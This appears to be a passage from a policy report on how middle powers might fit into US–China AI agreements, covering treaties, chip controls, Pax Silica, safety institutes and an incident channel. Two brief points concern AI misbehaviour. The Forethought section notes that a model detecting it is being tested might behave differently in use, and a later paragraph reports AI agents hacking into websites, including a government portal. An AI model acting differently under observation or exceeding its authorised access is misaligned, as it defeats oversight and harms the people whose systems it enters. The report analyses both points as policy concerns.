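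Resuming a race is far milder than a military strike, but it would still deny the outsider the equality it was seeking. The outsider's progress would cause the members to drop their limits, and because they have more chips, they would probably pull ahead again. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. By joining, a country would therefore make the agreement more binding on the members it feared, and both sides could use this argument when negotiating its entry.

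Some conditions for lifting the limits would also give outsiders a reason to interfere. Finke considers requiring a period without serious AI-related incidents, but points out that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A country that expected to be dominated once the members resumed training would have a motive to do so.

If Plan A collapsed, outsiders might gain. The United States and China would destroy the computing power they had added under the deal, while a country that had never joined would keep all of its chips. The more chips an outsider had, the more reason both powers would have to bring those chips under the same kill switches before any collapse, and the better the terms it could demand for agreeing.

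Finke expects the limit to rise gradually, and members could use each increase to show outsiders that restraint is rewarded. They could apply the higher limit to everyone and, before resuming larger training runs themselves, release a set quantity of chips to outsiders that inspectors had found compliant. Neither MIRI's draft nor Finke's recommendation includes such a step.

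## Middle powers outside an agreement between the United States and China

If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits like those in the draft treaties, countries such as Germany, India and Brazil would have to accept terms they had no part in setting. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk and to open a channel for AI incidents. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

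Middle powers already depend on decisions made in Washington. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) recounts how a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the directive, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

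### What a slower race gives and takes away

A country with no frontier developer would be safer if the race slowed, and it would give up little. In the earlier worked example, restraint cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, and Brazil would benefit from that as much as the United States. Governments would also have more time to protect banks and power grids. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks the misuse of AI might do harm earliest in middle powers, because criminals will see their rich populations as targets and their governments are less engaged with AI.

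The disadvantages of being outside the agreement are mostly political. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary, warns that talks about strategic stability could turn into rules for everyone else. It urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers define them between themselves. India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capability, and a training cap combined with a chip ban for non-members could freeze it. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) makes a similar complaint for Southeast Asia, which is about to run much of its finance and public administration on American and Chinese systems but has no seat at the talks.

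A deal could also weaken the rivalry that gives middle powers much of their bargaining power. As Washington and Beijing set more terms jointly, a third country can gain less by playing one against the other. The Tribune expresses hope that competition for markets will limit collusion between them.

Brazil's chance of winning the race would be close to zero, compared with one in five for the outsider in the worked example. If it were 1 percent, racing would be worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.016, and Brazil would hold back if it thought there was even a 3 percent chance that members would keep their promises. Members would therefore need to offer it very little to keep it from racing. To get a vote or a believable promise of non-interference, Brazil would need some other source of leverage.

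### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power could pick a patron. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that it is a desperate bet. The argument has four steps:

1. Once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow.
2. The lead eventually becomes a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overwhelm everyone else.
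3. Superpowers that expect this will race unless an international agreement prevents it. Either one of them wins, or someone loses control of a powerful system, or a superpower that is losing attacks the leader's programme and starts a major war.
4. Middle powers can neither compete nor reliably deter the others. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers could probably replace these supplies within a handful of years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to use its weapons, but its red lines would be vague, and it could not enforce them in small steps.

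The remaining option for a middle power is to ally with one superpower and hope that it develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. The superpower must then also respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer resist.

All these conditions must hold for the wager to succeed, so success is less likely than any one of them. In an invented example, the patron has a 50 percent chance of winning, an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding war and a 70 percent chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The wager then succeeds about 22 percent of the time. The paper assumes that no agreement stops the race. With an agreement in force, the patron no longer has to win. If the chances of keeping control and avoiding war also rise to 90 and 95 percent, the ally's chance of a good outcome rises to about 60 percent,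 a large gain from a deal it did not negotiate. But nothing in the deal makes the patron more likely to respect its ally, and a patron that no longer needs help against its rival might be less likely to.

The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is doubtful. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects leading powers to keep depending on outside resources and other countries, and to have trouble adopting AI. Both problems would make it hard to turn a technical lead into dominance. It also says the gap between great and middle powers may widen. A middle power could therefore fall far behind a patron that still needed it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research, though middle powers would still lose leverage if foreign companies automated large parts of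 their economies.

A middle power can ally with a superpower without submitting to it. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and to gain access to advanced models. Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates have what American companies need today, but a middle power that relies on an alliance is betting that its patron will still need what it offers once the patron has superintelligence.

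Some countries avoid choosing between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with a great power on selected issues and mediate between rival sets of rules. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, and the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026. Avoiding a choice may become harder. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, which says that governments cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

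### A coalition that demands limits

The team that described the Vassal's Wager also proposed an alternative. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), middle powers form a coalition without waiting for either superpower. Members accept inspections and limits, for which the paper suggests Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. They then put pressure on everyone else:

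- They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
- They agree in advance on a penalty for each dangerous step in AI research outside the system. Penalties escalate from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to full economic isolation.
- In extreme cases they may treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

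The superpowers would be outside this coalition. The trade restrictions would penalise them for not joining, and the escalating penalties would punish them for their conduct. Members would impose each penalty together so that no single country bore all the retaliation. As the coalition grew, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so that early signatories would not provoke a superpower while the group was still weak. The population test is harder to pass, since the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Brazil have roughly 30 percent of the world's output but only about 12 percent of its people. Together, the EU and India would narrowly pass both tests without other members,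 so India would have great influence over whether the agreement took effect.

A reader of the proposal objected that Washington could press coalition members one at a time and make early defection attractive, rather than confront the coalition as a whole. One author conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. He also argued that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that a race would end, at best, with an all-powerful United States dismantling that government's state.

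Another invented example shows why the objection is strong. Suppose success is worth 10 to each of twenty members, and each departure lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. A member that leaves then loses 0.5, so an American offer worth 1, perhaps guaranteed access to models, is enough to win it over. A penalty above 0.5 would keep it in the coalition, but every departure leaves fewer countries to impose the next penalty. The paper's second answer is to raise the value members place on success. If they valued it at 30, a member that left would lose 1.5 and the same offer would fail. That answer depends on leaders being convinced of the danger before the coalition forms, and on their successors staying convinced.

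Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but an "outright impossible sell". He objects that it has no off-ramps and richly rewards defection. He also thinks middle-power governments, short of money and worried about their standing, would distrust anyone who asked them to sacrifice national interests to a global mission.

Governments have so far taken a much milder approach. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not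 binding, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not ask outright for a slowdown. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reported that at the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI.

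By late October the call had more than 30 endorsements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The article summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits. These powers include some that did not sign at the launch, such as India and Japan. A company could meet the conditions without its government joining anything, which makes this approach easier to start than a coalition with embargoes. But Leicht doubts that market rules can still constrain American developers, because he expects them to enlist the US government against any European rule that becomes a real burden.

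### Pooling compute and talent

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford paper by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), proposes that middle powers build frontier AI themselves. It argues that if they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take their data, degrade the service or cut it off, and if they avoid those systems, they fall behind economically and militarily.

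Their figures show how far behind these countries already are. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China 231,000. The other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, about a fourteenth of the American total. The blueprint projects these costs at the frontier:

| | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
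| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries could fund the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each. Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Their partnership would have a few core facilities, share its research among members and admit other countries as less involved research partners.

Abecassis and colleagues also expect middle powers to be able to recruit the researchers they need. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people born in Canada or India who have spent their whole careers in California. The blueprint suggests that substantial salaries and an inspiring project might draw home a large share of leading researchers, or even a majority.

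The projected costs are for single runs and single clusters, and a developer needs many experiments and failed attempts to stay at the frontier. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a joint effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. Public funding is far short of that. The blueprint forecast five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public funds for as many as seven sites. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

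The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to make middle powers independent of. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-designed chips. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to a middle-power effort by attaching licence conditions to those chips or by using its security alliances to discourage participation. Under a US–China agreement, the agreement's members could refuse to sell the chips at all.

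The blueprint's goal would violate such an agreement. According to the earlier estimate from Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in less than three hours, so a single gigafactory could make its owners a legitimate target for sabotage or attack under MIRI's draft.

Brookings proposes a less ambitious plan, in which middle powers would pool data and some computing power to build AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers care who controls the system. They would adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download, where that was safe and cheap. This would make a cut-off like that of June 2026 easier to survive, though it would not close the gap at the frontier. It would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

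### Superintelligence that refuses to attack other states

Forethought published a two-stage proposal in 2026 that is meant to protect middle powers however far they fall behind. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence first.

In the first, middle powers preserve their leverage. They keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They threaten to supply China if the United States refuses. Later they could ask for kill switches on American data centres, which they would use if the United States withdrew access once it had superintelligence.

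In the second stage, middle powers demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, though it could still make America far richer than everyone else. The draft treaty for an Intelsat-style project includes a similar promise in its text, but here the refusal would be built into the AI itself. In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States would give up little by agreeing, because seizing other countries is not an important goal for it. In return, the middle powers would cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

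Outsiders could start by reading the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Forethought wants middle powers to demand access now to the specifications of powerful systems that the US government uses. A specification is weak evidence of how a model actually behaves, so inspectors would also have to watch the training and test the finished model with requests for help in attacking another country. They would then have to confirm that military data centres were running the same model they had tested. Even then, a model that detected it was being tested might behave differently in use.

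Even perfect inspection of the training would not guarantee that the promise would be kept. The United States could later retrain the model, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one that lacked the refusal, or send soldiers to destroy the data centres it ran on. To rule this out, inspectors would have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the trained AI. A later version of the proposal, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, compares this to verifying who would win a civil war.

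Retraining is probably the easiest change to hide. Adjusting a finished model can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so a government might do it on machines that inspectors never saw. The tamper-resistant chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could record retraining on declared hardware, but not on hidden older chips.

If inspection is perfect on the first day and there is a 10 percent chance each year that the government removes the refusal, there is an 81 percent chance that it is still in place after two years and a 35 percent chance after ten. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests a two-year commitment for a different reason, that a shorter hand-over of power would be easier to reverse. Two years might cover a period in which AI improved its own software so quickly that the supply of new chips hardly mattered. After that, further growth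 would need more chips, and the countries that make them would regain their leverage. The commitment would fail if the United States had built its own chip supply by then, or had become strong enough to take what it needed.

A refusal that nobody could remove would give outsiders a better guarantee, but it would require an AI that its own government could not overrule, and any mistake in the AI's training would also be permanent. One reader of the proposal thought it pointless to accept a greater risk of misaligned superintelligence so that some nations could have a larger share of the future.

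A US–China agreement might make a limited version easier to obtain. Each power would want the other's AI to refuse to attack it, and extending that refusal to all states would take little extra technical work. The powers might still object, because an AI that respected every state's sovereignty could not help them sabotage a prohibited project in a country that had not signed.

### Getting in without starting another race

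| Option | What it gives a middle power to bargain with | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning with one power | Whatever the patron still needs from it | Helps the patron pull ahead |
| Coalition with trade penalties | Combined markets and supplies | Slows it if the powers yield, but risks conflict |
| Joint frontier project | A capability that members want under their limits | Adds a competitor |
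| Shared industrial AI | Less to lose from a cut-off | Small |
| Control over chip supplies | The power to delay members' projects | Slows it, unless the supplier arms the other side |

A joint frontier project by middle powers would both get the attention of the agreement's members and alarm them, because it would create a new rival. If pooling raised a middle power's chance of winning from 1 percent to 10, racing would be worth 0.16 in the worked example, and the required trust in members' promises would rise from 3 percent to 30. Members would therefore have to offer more to keep the country out of the race. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination becomes harder as more countries develop advanced AI, because there are more parties to satisfy. If the project failed to win admission for the countries in it, they would have good reason to continue it.

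When an outsider controls supplies, members have more to lose by breaking a promise, but the outsider doesn't gain a frontier system of its own. Germany has some of this leverage through Europe's lithography and optics industries, and Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examined. Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure, because this would invite a confrontation. Threatening to supply China instead would be the most dangerous way to use them, since carrying out the threat would strengthen one side of the race.

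This leverage would also shrink as the superpowers built their own factories. Germany and its neighbours would do best to trade it early for lasting rights, such as places for their inspectors and a vote on raising the training limit. India's market and population would keep their value for longer, but mainly as part of a coalition. Brazil has less to offer. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income countries could end up in lower-value roles such as hosting data centres. Brazil could reduce that risk by making guaranteed access to the models a condition of supplying land and electricity.

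## Government arrangements in operation: safety institutes, chip supply and the US–China channel

Governments have not adopted any of the AI treaties described so far. The arrangements they run are looser, and only some concern safety. A network of AI safety institutes compares ways of testing models. American chip rules and Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, deal with who gets the hardware and how to keep it from rivals. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is about safety, although the two governments discuss it alongside tariffs, rare earths and chip sales.

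| | Subject | Who decides on admission | What outsiders are offered | What brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute network | Safety | The members, with no published procedure | Information and tools, where members see fit | Nothing |
| AI Diffusion Framework (withdrawn) | Supply | The United States | A capped number of chips for most countries | Being on the wrong list |
| Pax Silica | Supply | Apparently the US State Department and its partners | A statement that it targets nobody | Nothing in its text, but US chip rules apply by nationality |
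| US–China channel | Safety | The two governments | Nothing | Nothing |

### A network of testing bodies

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, an American think tank. At a summit in Seoul six months later, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect these institutes. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), its ten founding members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

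The US government strongly influenced that list. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place. Germany and Italy now take part only through the European Union. France had no officially named institute when it got its seat, so having one can't have been a strict condition of entry.

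The mission statement lists four priorities: research on risks, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development. Each includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to give anyone a particular test result. The statement contains no procedure for admitting new members.

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy just before the first meeting, thought the network was still a collection of separate bodies rather than an organisation. Their core, associate and observer tiers were meant to give it structure. They also proposed a small secretariat with permanent places, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for other core members. Working groups with a fixed end date would let the network try out newcomers before giving them lasting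 status.

Core members would need strong cybersecurity, which an applicant could achieve and let others check. But if core members kept a capable country at associate level because they distrusted its government, that country could do very little about it. Adan and colleagues expected formal ranks to leave some countries feeling they had been given less than they deserved.

The network's ten members seem to have remained a single class. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the membership unchanged. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American institute had already dropped when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

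By being absent from the network, China has lost a say in how others test AI, but no goods or markets, because the network imposes no penalties. CSIS thought the EU's AI Office might draw on the network's work when it wrote codes of practice for the largest models. Since those rules would mainly affect American firms, CSIS recommended the network to Washington as a way to influence them. Chinese companies selling such models in Europe would have to meet the same rules, even though no Chinese official had taken part in the network's work. The Australia Group's control lists affect non-members in a similar way.

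### China's counterpart

Three months after the San Francisco meeting, China presented its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University (its listed address), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

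As of mid-2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, though several of its members did. They tested for problems ranging from outputs that the Chinese government thinks harm the country's image to catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests hard to judge.

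The network and CnAISDA do not appear to have announced any joint test. A joint test would probably have to go through a CnAISDA member with its own testers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sharing information would be an easier start. Adan and colleagues listed several kinds that institutes could share at very low risk, including software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident. The US–China channel has no agreed definition of an incident, so it would benefit from one too.

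Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's origins to the late 2010s, when a small group of Chinese scientists began raising concerns, although its timing makes it look like a response to being left out of the network. High-level Chinese experts attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States launched their institutes, and the idea of a safety institute spread to China from there. The government seems to have backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Exclusion may have strengthened that wish, but China would have needed such a body even if the network had invited it, since it had no safety institute to send.

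### Sorting countries by chip allowance

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
- China, Russia and some twenty other states under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none.
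- Every other country faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met security standards could get more.

The United States imposed this tiered regime without negotiating a treaty. Countries in the middle group could improve their access through their conduct, but the United States alone decided which group they were in. The rule divided even the European Union, with ten members in the top group and seventeen below.

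The American cap limited the size of a country's AI industry more than dangerous training. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about six hours. A country in the middle group could therefore have exceeded that limit several times a day without breaking the American rule.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department objected that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The caps never took effect, so nobody can tell whether the middle group would have accepted them, bought Chinese chips instead or negotiated a move to a higher tier. But the episode shows that giving countries no say in their own status can create enough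 resentment to worry the country that assigns the tiers.

### Pax Silica and its inner group

The United States again grouped countries in December 2025, this time by agreement. Officials from Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel joined US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg in signing the founding declaration of Pax Silica, according to VOA (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to mutual prosperity, technological progress and economic security. It describes reliable supply chains as indispensable to economic security.

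Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed 20 countries and the EU in June 2026, among them Germany, the Netherlands, India, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. Later that summer, Bean counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. A wider group of 35 signed a looser statement on AI opportunity in June.

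On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The initiative now has something like three tiers, though none of its documents describes it that way. The outermost group has endorsed a general statement, the participants have signed up to supply-chain security, and the ten signatories have agreed on what they will protect together.

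Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed the text. It names two things to protect:

- Sensitive technologies, including the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need, if "hostile actors" could gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage from them.
- Critical infrastructure, including ports, transport, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

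Five proposed working groups would put this into practice, covering policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, cooperation on supply chains, safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The last is the closest to safety, but the declaration deals with theft, sabotage and hostile control, not with a developer losing control of its own system. A member could therefore meet every aim in the text while its companies trained dangerous models without testing them.

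The declaration also gives its signatories few guarantees. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but sets no chip quotas and contains no voting rule. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, five days after the signing, Trump told reporters he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and would penalise those that tried. If he means it, the Emirates and Qatar could lose investment they might have expected as partners. Bean mentions critics who call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

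The text contains no accession clause or criteria, so a country that wants to join the ten has no published route. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week, which suggests that existing participants can be added fairly easily. The Australia Group requires every member's consent to admit a country, but it tells applicants what they have to show.

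A country's position can depend heavily on a single administration, as the groups of January 2025 and November 2026 show. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates were in the capped middle group under the Diffusion Framework and are now half of the inner ten. Canada was in the top group, but Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica leaves out both Canada and Mexico. An outsider that gained entry by pleasing the present US government could lose its place under the next one.

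### The chip rule of November 2026

Around the time of the declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls with a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern" from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in another country. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) dates the rule to the day of the signing. Other accounts date it to the 16th, including a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

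The declaration's phrase "hostile actors" seems to describe conduct, although the declaration doesn't define it or say who decides which actors qualify. The chip rule, as Tseng describes it, depends instead on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer that had passed every safety test would face the same restriction as one that had done no tests. The restriction works like a penalty for non-membership, and a company cannot escape it by changing how it trains its models.

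The rule is also stricter in one respect than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let outsiders rent remote access to monitored chips in member countries. Renting has a safety advantage because the data centre's owner can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access. If a Chinese company moves its training from a rented cluster abroad to Chinese chips at home, it will probably have less computing power, but foreign governments will know less about how it uses that power.

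Direct sales continue on a smaller scale. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best that Chinese customers could buy under licence. The same day Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China and would accept no chips going there at all. KJZZ reports that his cabinet is divided, with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in favour of selling chips and Bessent more hawkish. Neither man has linked sales to any safety condition that a Chinese company or the Chinese government could meet. Beijing therefore has little reason to think that restraint in training would get it better chips.

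### Beijing's objection and its own organisation

When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be no "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng. She did not threaten a response, and said only that the two sides were in communication about the coming summit.

The State Department denied that Pax Silica had a target when it launched the initiative, describing it as "not about isolating others" in a statement carried by LatestLY. A source familiar with the 2026 declaration correctly told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text does not single out China. But in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of a race to be won and accused "our opponents" of using supply chains as a political weapon. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs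 to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China.

The denial is weak reassurance because a government that did want to isolate China would probably issue it too. It requires no concession and makes it easier for hesitant partners to sign. At almost the same time, the chip rule gave Beijing stronger evidence about American intentions. The United States could have made the denial more believable by publishing conditions under which a Chinese company could rent chips.

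China has responded to exclusive groups partly by founding its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries, and China launched it a year later. Kazakhstan belongs to both this organisation and Pax Silica. The draft State Department letter described in the previous section would make it harder to belong to both. If Washington sends the letter, a country could lose its place in Pax Silica for joining the Chinese organisation, even if its AI policy stayed the same.

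The proposal can't have been a reaction to Pax Silica, which didn't exist until five months later. Earlier chip controls and the institute network may have contributed. China's long-standing preference for the United Nations and other forums with wide membership, which Singer and colleagues describe, may also have played a part.

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the only arrangement in which the United States and China deal with AI safety as equals. According to the White House fact sheet, as summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and create a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for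 AI in general, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, by the American account, Xi agreed to use the term.

China's readout was one page long, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both governments' accounts include a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. In its statement, China also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

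Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). If such an agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. A call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and the government had chosen to pass the warning on.

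The US–China channel covers only those two countries. Australia suffered an incident but is not part of the channel. Middle powers would have to set up their own channels or hope that Washington or Beijing told them about an incident that affected them.

In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency notification channel Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed in September was not yet operational. The two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems. Neither government has since announced that the channel has opened.

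Even a working channel would do little to stop a race, though everyone would benefit if it made catastrophe less likely. In the earlier worked example, racing carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and restraint a 10 percent risk, and the outsider held back if it thought the chance that members would keep their promises was above 0.59. If the channel cuts both risks by five percentage points, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.34, and restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 times the chance that members keep their promises. The threshold therefore stays at about 0.6. If the channel only made racing safer, the threshold would rise to 0.63, and the outsider would need more confidence in the members before holding back.

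### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Headlines reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, and added that "we didn't get into the definition". At the White House the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details.

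The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails or quote either leader on a new AI commitment. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The reports are accurate about what Trump said, but there is no public evidence of an agreed text.

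Bessent was more specific. He said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person taking part. This overlaps with Xi's remark about human control, though that passage of the readout doesn't mention the armed forces. Outsiders would learn little about compliance by watching, because they couldn't tell from abroad whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds.

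In a speech to the APEC leaders on the same day as his meeting with Xi, Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it. This can be reconciled with the guardrails if they are a bilateral understanding with no international body behind them. That would leave out every country except the United States and China. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) noted that Trump portrayed these two as the only leading players in the field.

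Chip sales and export controls remained in dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in the article, thought both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

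### Staying closed while ahead

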